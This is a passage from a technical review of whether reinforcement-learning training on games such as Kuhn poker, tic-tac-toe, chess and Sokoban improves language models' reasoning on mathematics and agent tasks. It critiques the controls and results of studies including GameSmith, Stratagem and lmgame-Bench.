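A more relevant objection for games is that most of these tasks require a single answer. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) extends pass@k to agents that act over several rounds. On tasks without interaction, the models' curves stayed within 5 points of one another. On one type of interactive task, the agent trained by reinforcement learning was slightly worse with one attempt, but it moved ahead at about four attempts and kept widening its lead up to 64. This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found, and it is what we would expect if training taught the agent new ability. Yue and colleagues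 themselves suggest interaction over several turns as a way past the limits they observed.

Games also involve interaction, so they might teach a model new ways of playing. That would not by itself give the model a new ability in mathematics, where it still has to answer in a single response. Testing for new mathematical ability would require comparing game-trained models with their starting models over hundreds of attempts at each problem. GameSmith reports only pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, and GlyphBench's comparison stopped at three attempts.

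Researchers have also looked inside models for signs of new abilities, with mixed results. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that training mostly amplifies lines of reasoning that become dominant very early, which supports the view that training draws out existing ability. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were near zero at the start of training and grew steadily, alongside others that the base model already had. The paper presents these 13 as evidence of newly built abilities. They could also be new ways of triggering existing abilities, so evidence from the model's answers carries more weight.

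### How GameSmith makes its games

GameSmith has the best controls for separating the effect of games from the effect of training in general. Li and colleagues wanted many more games than the three in SPIRAL, so they had GPT-5 write them. In one role, GPT-5 designs a game and writes its rules in English. In another, it codes only certain functions, such as those that determine which moves are legal or which hand wins. Fixed code does the rest, including assigning rewards and hiding each player's private information. In one of the new games, a player who completes a line loses. In another, each player's cards are added up and the sum is divided by a fixed number, and players bet on who has the higher remainder.

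Machine-written games can contain rule mistakes that produce false rewards, so GameSmith replays each game many times from fixed random seeds to check, for example, that it ends and that hidden cards stay hidden. A second model, Qwen3-32B, then writes its own version from the same rules without access to the first, and GameSmith rejects the game if the two versions ever give different results. When Li and colleagues planted 30 faults in the code, the checks caught all of them. Only comparison with the second version exposed the three games that gave the loser the win, because such a game still ends properly and its rewards still sum to zero.

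The final collection has 26 new games and SPIRAL's original three. Changes to the rules, the board or deck size, and how the text presents the position bring the total to 336 variants.

### Games against other reasoning data

In the first stage of training, Qwen3-32B played these games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained copies of the same smaller models on Qwen3-32B's solutions to logic puzzles, spatial problems and competition mathematics. They kept only solutions with correct answers, removed problems that overlapped with the tests and used the same amount of text. They trained another set of copies to imitate play in SPIRAL's three games. The table gives average pass@1 over 13 tests.

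| Model | Start | After non-game data | After SPIRAL's three games | After all GameSmith games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 15.3 points from training on non-game data, which is 90% of the 17.0 points it gained from SPIRAL's games. The share was 82% for the larger Qwen model and 69% for GLM. For Mistral-Nemo, non-game data was better than games by 5.8 points, and training on games was slightly worse than no training. Games led on three of the four models, but their average lead across all four was 0.6 points.

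Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on games, and some of it probably wasn't new ability. On a test that asks who holds which object after a series of swaps, Qwen3-8B-Base started at 51.1, well below the 74.2 scored by the smaller model in the same family. After non-game training, it scored 99.1. The larger model is very unlikely to have been that much worse at following swaps, so its starting score must have understated its ability.

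But the 17 points may partly reflect new ability. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before even with many attempts. If that happened here, the new ability came from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model, and the games were one of several ways to pass it on.

The small number of games needed is another hint that games draw out ability the model already had. The 4-billion-parameter model's average reached 62.3 after about 1,000 recorded games and then stayed flat. That is enough practice to change how a model approaches problems in general, but it seems too little to teach it much mathematics or science.

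### Evidence that the content of the games matters

The overall averages hide an odd pattern. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base by type of test:

| Tests | Start | After non-game data | After all GameSmith games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 | 40.6 | 45.7 |
| Knowledge | 42.9 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Logic | 54.9 | 84.1 | 83.4 |
| Spatial reasoning and tracking | 59.5 | 80.4 | 78.4 |

Compared with training on non-game data, training on games did best in mathematics, even though mathematics made up 43% of the non-game data. It did slightly worse in logic and tracking, which resemble what players do. The lead in mathematics also appeared in Qwen3-8B-Base (51.6 to 44.4) and GLM (40.3 to 34.5), so it is unlikely to be luck. This is the strongest evidence in the study that some of the benefit is specific to games.

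Li and colleagues note that many of the new games involve arithmetic, such as adding up cards or valuing collections of resources. This could help explain why training on them led to better mathematics results than training on SPIRAL's three games, but it hardly explains why it also beat training on actual mathematics problems. A better explanation may be that those problems were too easy. Two of the three mathematics sources in the non-game data, MetaMathQA and OpenMathInstruct-2, consist largely of machine-made variations on standard exercises, which a model as strong as Qwen3-32B can solve with little reasoning. A difficult board position might produce longer and more careful reasoning, and a model that learned to imitate it would do better on hard problems. The lead over non-game data was in fact largest on OlympiadBench (8.2 points) and AMC (7.8).

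If this is right, the advantage came from practice at long reasoning, and difficult mathematics problems might have helped just as much. The comparison matched the total amount of text but not the length or difficulty of each example. Longer reasoning can't explain every gain from games, because GlyphBench's training made answers about a third shorter. But it is still a plausible explanation for GameSmith's gain, because the model there copied a teacher that reasons at length.

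Training on a wider variety of games also helped. With the number of recorded games held constant, the average for Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23, where a family is a game and its variants. Four families should have been nearly enough if only the format of the answers or the teacher's style mattered, so the result suggests that the content of the practice matters, much as more levels helped in CoinRun. It doesn't show that the content has to be games, since nobody varied the number of non-game sources in the same way. The number of families isn't the only thing that matters, because training on SPIRAL's three games gave an average of 60.6, higher than the average for four families.

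The conclusion depends on the comparison, as it does with Tong and colleagues' mathematics datasets. The non-game data, at 60.8, would have ranked above four families of games and below 23.

### A control that removed too much

Li and colleagues ran another control to measure how much of the benefit came from learning the answer format. They deleted the teacher's reasoning from the game records and left only the moves, each in the box that the tests also require. After training on these records, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 28.8, almost 17 points lower than before. This seems to rule out format as an explanation, since the model practised the format and got worse.

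But the training also taught the model to answer without reasoning. Only 1% of its answers opened with the boxed result before training, compared with 99.9% afterwards, so it was answering competition problems without any working. The three larger models were worse still, and wrote the result in square brackets, as if it were a game move, in more than two thirds of their answers. Li and colleagues accept that the score reflects this loss of reasoning rather than ability. The control shows that the benefit depends on written reasoning, but it can't show how much a model would gain from learning the format while still reasoning as before.

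A better version would train the model on its own solutions, both correct and incorrect, put into the required format. Another would follow Shao and colleagues in rewarding any boxed answer, correct or not, which leaves the model free to reason.

### What self-play added

In GameSmith's second stage, the models played against themselves. With 336 variants, SPIRAL's method of keeping a separate running average for each game and seat works badly, because most variants come up only a few times. Li and colleagues instead estimate the expected result by combining the other recent results for that game and seat with a prediction from similar games:

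$$b = \frac{K\,\bar{y} + \kappa\, m}{K + \kappa}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average of $K$ other results, $m$ is the prediction, and $\kappa$ sets the prediction's weight. With $K = 4$ and $\kappa = 4$, the average and the prediction count equally. If the other four results average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3 and a win counts for 0.7. A further adjustment gives less credit for moves made from already good positions.

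Self-play with this method raised Qwen3-4B-Base by 2.4 points, from 62.5 to 64.9. With SPIRAL's averages on the same games, the model reached only 62.7. The larger Qwen model gained 2.8 points, Mistral-Nemo 0.9 and GLM 0.3. Mistral-Nemo and GLM are post-trained, so their small gains again fit what would be expected if games draw out ability the model already had.

The 2.4-point gain from self-play is probably not just noise, since a second run that played each variant once per step reached 65.0. But two other runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, which differed only in how they set $\kappa$, were 1.6 and 1.7 points apart at two of three checkpoints. Such a small change can evidently produce differences of that size, so there is reason for caution about both the self-play gain and the 1.7-point lead of games over non-game data. The published self-play scores also come from selected checkpoints,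 while the scores after imitation come from the end of training, so the comparison may slightly favour self-play.

If self-play had taught the model important new skills, the model should also have become much better at games. Li and colleagues tested this on game variants it hadn't trained on, in best-of-three matches against Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an ordinary post-trained model of the same size. It won 39.7% of matches before self-play and 42.5% after, so it still lost most of them.

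This stage has no non-game control, so the 2.4 points could come from playing games or from more reinforcement learning of any kind with correct rewards. The annotated problems could provide that control, because they have known answers and an answer checker could supply the rewards. Li and colleagues argue, however, that these problems have no further use once imitation is over, whereas games can go on supplying rewards. SPIRAL has the closest comparison, in which mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average slightly more than games did.

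## Which habits of reasoning carry over and when they break down

If training on poker improves a model's algebra, the usual explanation is that games reward general habits of reasoning, which the model then applies to other problems. A player who checks each case, weighs what an action earns on average and tracks the changing position should win more often than one who doesn't. The model may already have these habits, and training could simply make it use them more regularly.

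### The same habit in poker and in algebra

Liu and colleagues give an example from SPIRAL of a model checking cases. The model holds the jack in Kuhn poker and faces a bet. It writes out that it will lose one chip if it folds and two if it calls, and then folds.

In the matching mathematics problem, the model has to find whole numbers $m$ and $n$ that satisfy

$$m^2 + 2\cdot 3^n = m(2^{n+1} - 1)$$

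It tries the values of $n$ one at a time, since each gives a quadratic equation in $m$. For $n$ = 0, 1 and 2 there are no real solutions. For $n$ = 3 the equation becomes $m^2 + 54 = 15m$, so $m$ is 6 or 9. For $n$ = 4 there is no whole-number solution. For $n$ = 5, $m$ is 9 or 54.

The two pieces of reasoning look alike, but the player with the jack has only two options, so checking both is enough, while the equation has a case for every value of $n$. The published excerpt stops at $n$ = 5, by which point all the solutions have appeared. A proof would also have to rule out every larger $n$, and the poker reasoning has no similar step.

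Liu and colleagues illustrate two more habits, calculating expected value and recognizing patterns, with examples that contain mistakes. One mathematics problem asks for the average of $A + BC + DEF$ over all orderings of six numbers. The model assumes that the average of $BC$ equals the average of $B$ times the average of $C$. This rule works for independent quantities, but places in an ordering aren't independent. With only two numbers, 1 and −1, each place would average zero, but the product of the two places would always be −1.

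In the poker example of pattern recognition, the model holds a jack, the worst card, and notes that its opponent won two earlier rounds with a king. It concludes that betting might exploit the opponent's "aggressive calling pattern". But a bet with a jack wins only if the opponent folds, so frequent calling is a reason not to bet. A habit can therefore appear in the text without improving the reasoning.

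### Counting habits with a language-model judge

To see how common these habits were, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label 290 records of Kuhn poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. These are the results from late in training:

| Habit | Game records | Mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Checking cases | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected value | 78% | 28% |
| Recognizing patterns | 35% | 45% |

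Liu and colleagues interpret the figures as rates of transfer. In their view, checking cases transfers almost perfectly, pattern recognition grows stronger, and expected-value reasoning transfers less because few mathematics problems involve decisions under uncertainty.

But the percentages measure how common each habit is in each subject, and a habit can be common in both without having transferred. Mathematicians check cases too, so the model could have learned the habit from their writing. A better measure would compare the change in how often the habits appear in the model's mathematics solutions with the same change in a control model's. The habits did become more common in the game records as mathematics scores rose from 31.2 to 39.6, but many things change together during a training run.

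The labelling method also made a finding of transfer more likely. In one prompt, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 which patterns appeared in both subjects and added, "These show transfer". They focused on games the model had won, so the counts don't reveal whether it reasoned differently when it lost. They checked some of the labels by hand, which is some evidence that GPT-4.1 could recognize a habit, but not that the habit improved the answers.

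The labels can also overstate the model's reasoning. In one example, partway through training, the model starts heading the three parts of a physics question "Case 1", "Case 2" and "Case 3". Liu and colleagues describe this as explicit case analysis, though the parts are separate questions rather than alternatives to rule out. The model still gets the last part wrong. It later gets it right by correctly rounding 13.8 to the nearest power of ten, a step that doesn't involve case analysis.

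Testing whether a habit causes the gains requires changing the habit while keeping everything else the same. For example, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same games, excluding every response that checks cases from the first copy's training. For the second copy, they would exclude the same number of responses, matched for length and game results, whether or not those responses check cases. If the first copy then improved less at mathematics, checking cases probably contributed to the gain. Liu and colleagues didn't run this kind of experiment.

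The count also leaves out the habit of tracking a changing state. In GameSmith, the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on spatial and tracking tests after imitating games than after imitating other reasoning data, even though games seem like ideal practice for this habit.

### Rewarding reasoning that looks transferable

Stratagem, which Feng and colleagues released in April 2026, comes closer to an intervention because it changes which reasoning the training rewards. It uses SPIRAL's three games and self-play, but GPT-4 also gives two scores to the reasoning in a sample of the games played.

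The transferability score, $\varphi$, runs from 0 to 1. It combines ratings for abstract concepts (35%), clear structure (35%) and reliance on general principles (30%), each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge's main test is whether the argument would still make sense if a term such as "King" became "Option A". The evolution score, $\psi$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how the reasoning develops over a game. It combines ratings for logical coherence (40%), growing depth (35%) and adaptation to the opponent (25%), each rated −1, 0 or 1. If $A$ is the advantage SPIRAL would use, the new advantage is

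$$A_{\text{mod}} = A\,\varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

Suppose a win has an advantage of 0.8. The judge gives the reasoning 0.5 for abstraction, 1 for structure and 0.5 for principles, so $\varphi$ is 0.675. The reasoning is coherent and gets deeper but doesn't adapt, so $\psi$ is 0.75. The new advantage is 0.54 + 0.15 = 0.69. A win based on a rule of thumb such as "kings usually win" might score zero on both $\varphi$ and $\psi$, and the model would learn nothing from it.

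The score $\varphi$ multiplies the advantage, so it applies to losses as well as wins, and an abstract argument that loses is penalized more than a rule of thumb that loses. It therefore encourages abstract reasoning mainly to the extent that such reasoning wins games. The evolution score, by contrast, rewards the quality it measures whether the model wins or loses.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and compared it with their own run of SPIRAL. They also trained a version without the evolution score. The table separates the three small competition tests, which have 100 questions in total, from the six larger tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming.

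| Training | Three small tests | Average of six larger tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 44.9 |
| SPIRAL | 23% | 52.6 |
| Stratagem without evolution score | 28% | 54.7 |
| Stratagem | 34% | 55.2 |

Stratagem beats SPIRAL by 11 questions on the small tests and by 2.6 points on the larger ones. Feng and colleagues emphasise that the evolution score helped on eight of the nine tests, but on the larger tests it added only half a point on average.

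Another of their comparisons gives a rough idea of how much such results vary by chance. They tried several weights for the evolution score. Training with a weight of 0.01 should be almost the same as training without the score, yet the two runs differed by 3.8 points on MMLU-Pro and 4.7 on Minerva Math. The published method uses a weight of 0.2, which did best of the five they compared on these same tests, so some of its advantage may come from selection.

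Stratagem's lead over SPIRAL also depends on comparing it with a SPIRAL run that had a much smaller training budget than the original. On the eight tests that both papers use, Stratagem averages 43.3, while Liu and colleagues report 44.5 for the original SPIRAL run. The scores Stratagem uses in training may therefore help a model learn faster from games without giving it better reasoning habits in the end.

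Feng and colleagues also report that Stratagem beat SPIRAL on all five tests they gave a post-trained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They don't give the model's scores before game training, so the comparison doesn't show whether either method improved it.

Human raters found that the rewarded qualities became more common. Five people read 50 game records from each model without knowing which model had produced them, and rated the reasoning from 1 to 5. Abstraction averaged 3.24 for SPIRAL and 4.06 for Stratagem, and progression averaged 3.08 and 4.18. GPT-4's scores agreed fairly well with those of two other language models. But the raters read only game records, so their ratings don't show whether the same qualities appeared in mathematics or caused the gains there.

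More abstract reasoning can still be wrong. In one of Stratagem's published poker examples, the model holds a jack, faces a bet, and puts the expected loss from folding at zero and the risk from calling at two chips. Folding loses one chip if the model counts the chip it has already put in the pot, and calling risks only one if it doesn't. The model has mixed the two ways of counting, but Feng and colleagues present this as a formal calculation of expected value.

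The evolution score gives −1 to empty reasoning and tends to penalise very short reasoning, so it may work partly by keeping the model writing. A useful control would replace GPT-4's scores with random ones, or with scores for length alone. Stratagem's reward is also no longer fully verifiable because it includes GPT-4's scores for the reasoning, and any benefit may come partly from GPT-4 rather than from the games.

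### What small models learn from tic-tac-toe

Researchers can also look for good reasoning habits in a game where they know the best move in every position. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 reachable positions. Each model saw one position at a time, rather than learning through self-play, and earned rewards for using the right format, making a legal move and choosing a best move. A search program had worked out the best moves in advance.

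The training improved the models' play. The largest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose a best move in 8.0% of positions before training and 75.6% after its most successful training. It was about as accurate on new positions as on those it had practised, so it hadn't just memorised answers. In positions with at least five legal moves, it found a best move 63.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for random legal moves. It played 154 complete games without an illegal or unreadable move, while the untrained model forfeited 121 of 160 games by making such a move.

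But the skill depended heavily on how the position looked. When the prompt showed the board as a grid of characters instead of describing it in words, the best accuracy was only 50.3%. The model also struggled when the board was rotated or reflected. For example, a quarter turn clockwise moves the best move from the top left corner to the top right. Across pairs of boards that differed only by a rotation or reflection, the model chose matching moves for only 56.7% when it had trained on positions from the same group of rotations and reflections, and 57.7% when it hadn't.

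Some mismatches between symmetric boards are legitimate, because a position can have several equally good moves. But even when each board had only one best move, the model chose matching moves on only about 60% of pairs. Ordinary mistakes explain part of this shortfall, since a perfect player would match on every pair even without any concept of symmetry. Still, a model that recognized the boards as the same position would choose matching moves even when it was wrong, and this model often didn't.

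Nagar and Tan also trained simple classifiers to read facts about a position from the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 1.0 at identifying whose turn it was, before and after the model's training. For the strategic situation, such as a guaranteed win or a need to block, they scored 0.686 before training and 0.684 after, even though the model's play had improved greatly.

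This doesn't prove that the model had no strategy. Nagar and Tan measured its activity at the end of the prompt, before it wrote any reasoning, so they would have missed a strategy that it worked out in words. That gap matters because the case for transfer from games rests mostly on written reasoning.

The written reasoning wasn't reliable either. In one published example, the model plans several moves ahead and concludes that it can force a win, but its plan has the opponent blocking on an occupied square. Nagar and Tan count its move as optimal, which is true only because both available moves lose. A judge looking for planning ahead would probably find it in this flawed reasoning too.

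Nagar and Tan also tested directly whether the model's internal activity determines its choice of move. They made 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves. While the model processed one board, they replaced its internal activity at a late layer with its activity from the other board. The model then chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement and 12 when the activity came from an unrelated board. The same replacement at three earlier layers had no effect. This method identifies where the model settles on a move, and researchers could in principle use it to test whether a habit learned in games also affects a mathematics answer.

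The study tested only tic-tac-toe play, so it isn't direct evidence about transfer. Larger models or self-play might also produce better strategic features. But the study shows that a model can get much better at a game while showing little sign of the general ideas a person might expect the game to teach.

### A good habit that disappeared on harder problems

A model can also learn a good habit and then stop using it when problems get harder. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) reports this for string equations, which aren't games but do have verifiable rewards. The model receives a short program and the string of digits it produced, and has to find several different inputs that would produce the same string.

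Suppose the input is two digits and the program outputs their absolute difference twice. If the output is 22, the model can reason that the digits must differ by 2 and write down 20, 31 and 42. Pang and Wang call this derivation. The model could also try whole inputs such as 57 or 83 and check each one, which they call enumeration.

After training on 18 programs that had four- to six-digit outputs and required two answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got about 90% right on six new programs of similar difficulty and used derivation in 85% of its responses. As in SPIRAL, a language-model judge labeled the responses, but the distinction was clearer here, and the judge agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 responses.

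Pang and Wang then tested the model on harder problems. Its accuracy stayed above 80% when it had to find three to six answers instead of two. They also tried three harder variants: one with longer outputs, one with longer outputs and more answers, and one with programs that changed the length of the string. On these, the model used derivation in fewer than 50% of its responses. Its accuracy fell to 6% on the programs that changed the string's length, which were the least like the training problems. The model failed mostly because it tried one combination of digits after another until it ran out of space.

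The model could derive answers, and had done so on most problems of the original difficulty. It also seemed to choose its method too early. A classifier given the model's internal activity from before it began to reason could predict better than chance whether it would derive or guess, so the model may have chosen partly out of habit, before analysing the program.

### Why problems with one answer helped

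Pang and Wang then trained another copy in which half the problems used programs with only one possible input for each output. These problems weren't clearly harder, and they were less like the tests, which asked for several answers. But on the programs that changed the length, the share of responses that used derivation rose from 48.0% to 91.6%, and accuracy rose from 6.0% to 25.2%. They repeated both training runs twice with new seeds and data and got similar results.

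The likely reason is that guessing works less often when there is only one answer. In the two-digit example, 16 of the 100 possible inputs produce 22, so a random guess succeeds 16% of the time. If only one input worked, a guess would succeed 1% of the time, or one time in 100,000 with five digits. Training rewards successful guesses as well as derivation, so when guesses almost never succeed, nearly all the reward goes to derivation.

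Pang and Wang express this in terms of how much each step improves the chance of success. If $p(s_t)$ is the chance of eventually succeeding from the text written so far, the credit that a step deserves is

$$A_t = p(s_{t+1}) - p(s_t)$$

Suppose the answer to a problem is a number from 00 to 99, and the model guesses at random among the possibilities it hasn't ruled out. Working out the first digit raises its chance of being right from 1% to 10%, so that step deserves 9 percentage points of credit. Ruling out a single wrong answer raises the chance by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. The training algorithm rewards whole responses and doesn't measure these differences, but over many attempts, steps that deserve more credit receive more on average. Rewarding only the final answer can therefore teach a method of reasoning if the method makes enough difference to the result.

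Controls support this explanation. Adding more programs with several possible inputs didn't help, so the benefit didn't come just from variety. Shortening the response limit and adding restrictions on the digits, which both made guessing less useful, also led to more derivation. This is stronger evidence than the counts in SPIRAL because Pang and Wang changed the incentive for a habit and then saw both the habit and the scores change.

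Even so, on the programs that changed the length, the improved model used the right method, derivation, in more than nine out of ten responses but got only a quarter of the answers right. A copy, trained on three single-answer problems for every multiple-answer one, used derivation even more but was less accurate overall, partly because it made more mistakes in carrying out the method. In one response, it worked through the first few digits correctly, wrote that it would solve the rest "similarly", and then gave two wrong answers.

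The benefit for ordinary mathematics was also small. Across six tests, the starting model averaged 35.1, the model trained only on multiple-answer problems averaged 35.9, and the model trained on both kinds averaged 39.8. Most of that last model's gain came from three small competition tests. On the three larger tests, the models averaged 49.9, 50.1 and 51.1, in the same order.

If the same explanation holds for games, models should be less likely to learn careful reasoning from games they can often win with careless play. In Kuhn poker, for example, players have only two actions to choose from at each turn, and luck decides many hands. A longer game in which one mistake usually leads to a loss might reward careful reasoning more consistently, as long as the model won often enough to learn from it.

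Pang and Wang tried something similar in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on ordinary levels. For another copy, they mixed in smaller levels that it had to solve in at most two more moves than the shortest solution, which made aimless moves less likely to succeed. The first copy's success rate reached 24% and then fell below 10%, while the second's climbed to about 30%. They trained each copy only once, so the difference could partly be luck, and they didn't test whether the more careful play carried over to anything else.

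## Whether training on games improves planning over many steps

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by working out their consequences in advance. Each action changes the situation in which the model has to choose the next one, and some actions are irreversible. Mistakes are therefore harder to correct than in a mathematics question, where a model can notice a wrong line and start again because nothing outside its own text has changed.

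The Sokoban position below illustrates this. The player is `@`, the box is `$`, the goal is `.` and walls are `#`. The player can push the box but can't pull it.

```
#######
#     #
# @$  #
#   . #
#######
```

The player can solve the puzzle in four moves by pushing the box right once, walking round to stand above it and pushing it down. Pushing right twice instead leaves the box against the right-hand wall. To move it left again, the player would have to stand inside the wall, so the box can now only move up and down a column that doesn't contain the goal. The puzzle is now unsolvable, but the game doesn't end, and a player who hasn't noticed could make another fifty moves. Training that rewards only the final result would penalize the good first push in this attempt as much as the second, which made the puzzle unsolvable.

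A small error is also more likely to ruin a longer plan. If a model makes an unrecoverable mistake with probability $p$ at each step, it completes $n$ steps with probability $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 1%, the model has a 78% chance of completing 25 steps and a 37% chance of completing 100.

Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) suggest in *SokoBench* that this arithmetic may explain why three reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, failed at an almost trivial form of Sokoban. The map was a corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a box in between, so the models only had to repeat one move the right number of times. Performance declined consistently once the solution took more than 25 moves. Monti and colleagues suspect a fundamental limit on planning ahead. But the models had to write out the whole plan without seeing the board change, and a corridor offers no choices,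 so the test probably measures counting more than planning. Letting the models call a program that finds the best route helped only modestly. Since that program does the planning, the remaining failures presumably came from the models describing the map to it wrongly.

### Learning to plan in chess

Planning can't transfer from a game unless the model first learns to plan in the game, and chess is a demanding test of that. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. Each model received a position and a list of the legal moves, reasoned in writing and chose a move.

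The researchers compared two rewards. The sparse reward was 1 if the move matched the puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise. The dense reward was a separate chess network's estimate of the probability of winning after the move. With the dense reward, even a model that never finds the best move can learn which of its moves are better. The dense reward generally worked better, and the sparse one failed completely for two of the three models.

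Even with the dense reward, the share of puzzles solved with every move right levelled off at 25–30%. Hwang and colleagues give a figure of 60–80% for human experts. Training two of the models first on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from o3, a stronger model, made their reasoning more thorough, but their accuracy levelled off no higher.

Hwang and colleagues attribute the result to how little the models knew about chess to begin with. When asked for the position that results from one to five given moves, the untrained models scored 0%. That test is harsh, because one wrong character in the coded position counts as failure. But the models that had been taught to follow instructions also chose the better of two moves only 52–54% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that can't work out the board after a move can't plan two moves ahead, however well it reasons otherwise. The training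 also made only one pass through its positions, a tiny fraction of AlphaZero's practice.

Some of the puzzle accuracy may come from hints in the list of legal moves rather than from planning. The list used standard chess notation, which marks a check with `+` and checkmate with `#`. In one published example, the model correctly chose a move marked as checkmate after describing it as "one possible capture method". When the researchers switched to a notation without these marks, performance dropped sharply. They suggest that the models had seen less of that notation in pretraining, but the loss of the hints could also explain the drop.

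Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, removed the hints and instead addressed models' tendency to propose the same few moves repeatedly. If none of a model's attempts includes the best move, their method deletes the moves the model has tried from the list and asks again. This improved both puzzle accuracy and play in whole games, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way solved more puzzles than a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the method.

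Zhang and colleagues also found that training on a fixed set of positions gave better results on puzzles, while training on positions from games against a chess engine gave better play over whole games. Finding one good move and playing a long game well are evidently somewhat different skills, even within chess, but they overlap. Nagar and Tan's tic-tac-toe model was trained only on single positions, yet it chose a best move 77% of the time in completed games and drew all 16 of its games against one commercial model. It still lost 84 of its 154 games, although a perfect player never loses at tic-tac-toe.

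In October 2026, a new system far exceeded these results. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a system of 4 billion parameters with an estimated rating of 2697 on the chess site Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Two leading general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 2201 and 2071.

QUEEN connects a small language model to Leela, an existing chess network that plays at a nearly superhuman level, so that the language model can use Leela's internal representation of the position. QUEEN then improves by searching in words. It names three promising moves and explains the position that follows each. Another language model merges the three explanations into one that says which move is best and why, and QUEEN is trained to write that explanation directly. The chess engine Stockfish helps filter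 out bad examples. Seven rounds of this process raised QUEEN's rating from 1782 to 2697.

When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces, the version that should have started those rounds at 1782 was rated 514, the same as a model that had lost every game. This fits Hwang and colleagues' explanation well, since a small language model could play strongly once something else supplied the knowledge of chess. But QUEEN learned from a chess network, an engine and other models' explanations rather than from the results of its games, so it is not evidence for game training. The tests also covered only chess.

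Predicting a whole line of play remained harder than choosing a move. In ordinary positions, QUEEN's first move was free of serious mistakes 97.1% of the time, but its full predicted line was free of them only 66.6% of the time. Gemini's figures were 89.0% and 63.0%, so QUEEN's lead shrank from 8.1 percentage points on the first move to 3.6 over the full line.

### From Sokoban and Tetris to an online shop

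The first version of *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a set of video games for testing language models, includes an early experiment on whether training on games helps models with other tasks that take many steps. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban with a six-by-six board, and another on Tetris with a four-by-four board and pieces two squares long.

They then tested both copies on other tasks. Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. WebShop is a simulated online shop in which the model has to find and buy a product that fits a description. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and BIRD asks for database queries. These are the scores:

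| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, 8×8 board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two types of piece | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld, text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, 1D | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, 2D | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
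| GSM8K, one attempt | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

The paper concludes that spatial reasoning and planning carried over to the other games, Blocksworld and WebShop, but not to mathematics or coding. Both copies got worse on BIRD.

The Blocksworld results suggest, more narrowly, that Sokoban taught the model to read a layout rather than to plan better. The copy trained on Sokoban improved a great deal on the 1D and 2D versions, which presumably lay the blocks out spatially, but not at all on the version in words. Better planning should have raised its score there too, since 64.7 left plenty of room to improve. Learning to read a layout would still be useful transfer, given how often models lose track of the board. But the model had not learned much planning to transfer, because it still failed three quarters of the Sokoban puzzles it had practised.

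WebShop is the most interesting result because shopping has no grid, and the score nearly tripled. But the starting score of 7.0 comes from a prompt that asks the model to write out its thinking. In a comparison without the thinking, in lmgame-Bench's appendix, the untrained model scored 37.9 and the game-trained copies scored between 41.8 and 43.8. So most of the 12-point gain looks like recovery from a prompt that the original model handled badly, much as some base models recover from an unsuitable chat template. The 4 to 6 points gained without the thinking could be a real benefit, but there was no control trained on something other than games, so they could also come from practice at taking turns and giving actions in the required form.

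### Losses on other agent tasks

A larger study from Meta found the opposite effect on WebShop. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one environment at a time and tested it on the others, repeating every experiment with three seeds. The untrained model almost never succeeded in WebShop, so they first trained it there briefly, which raised its success rate to 34.4%. Training it on Sokoban then raised its success rate in Sokoban by 36 points but lowered its success rate in WebShop to 15.0%. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating food, its success rate fell from 25.8% to 20.5%.

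They repeated the experiment with a second starting model that had also learned from examples of ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Its losses were smaller, but training on Sokoban still lowered all three scores:

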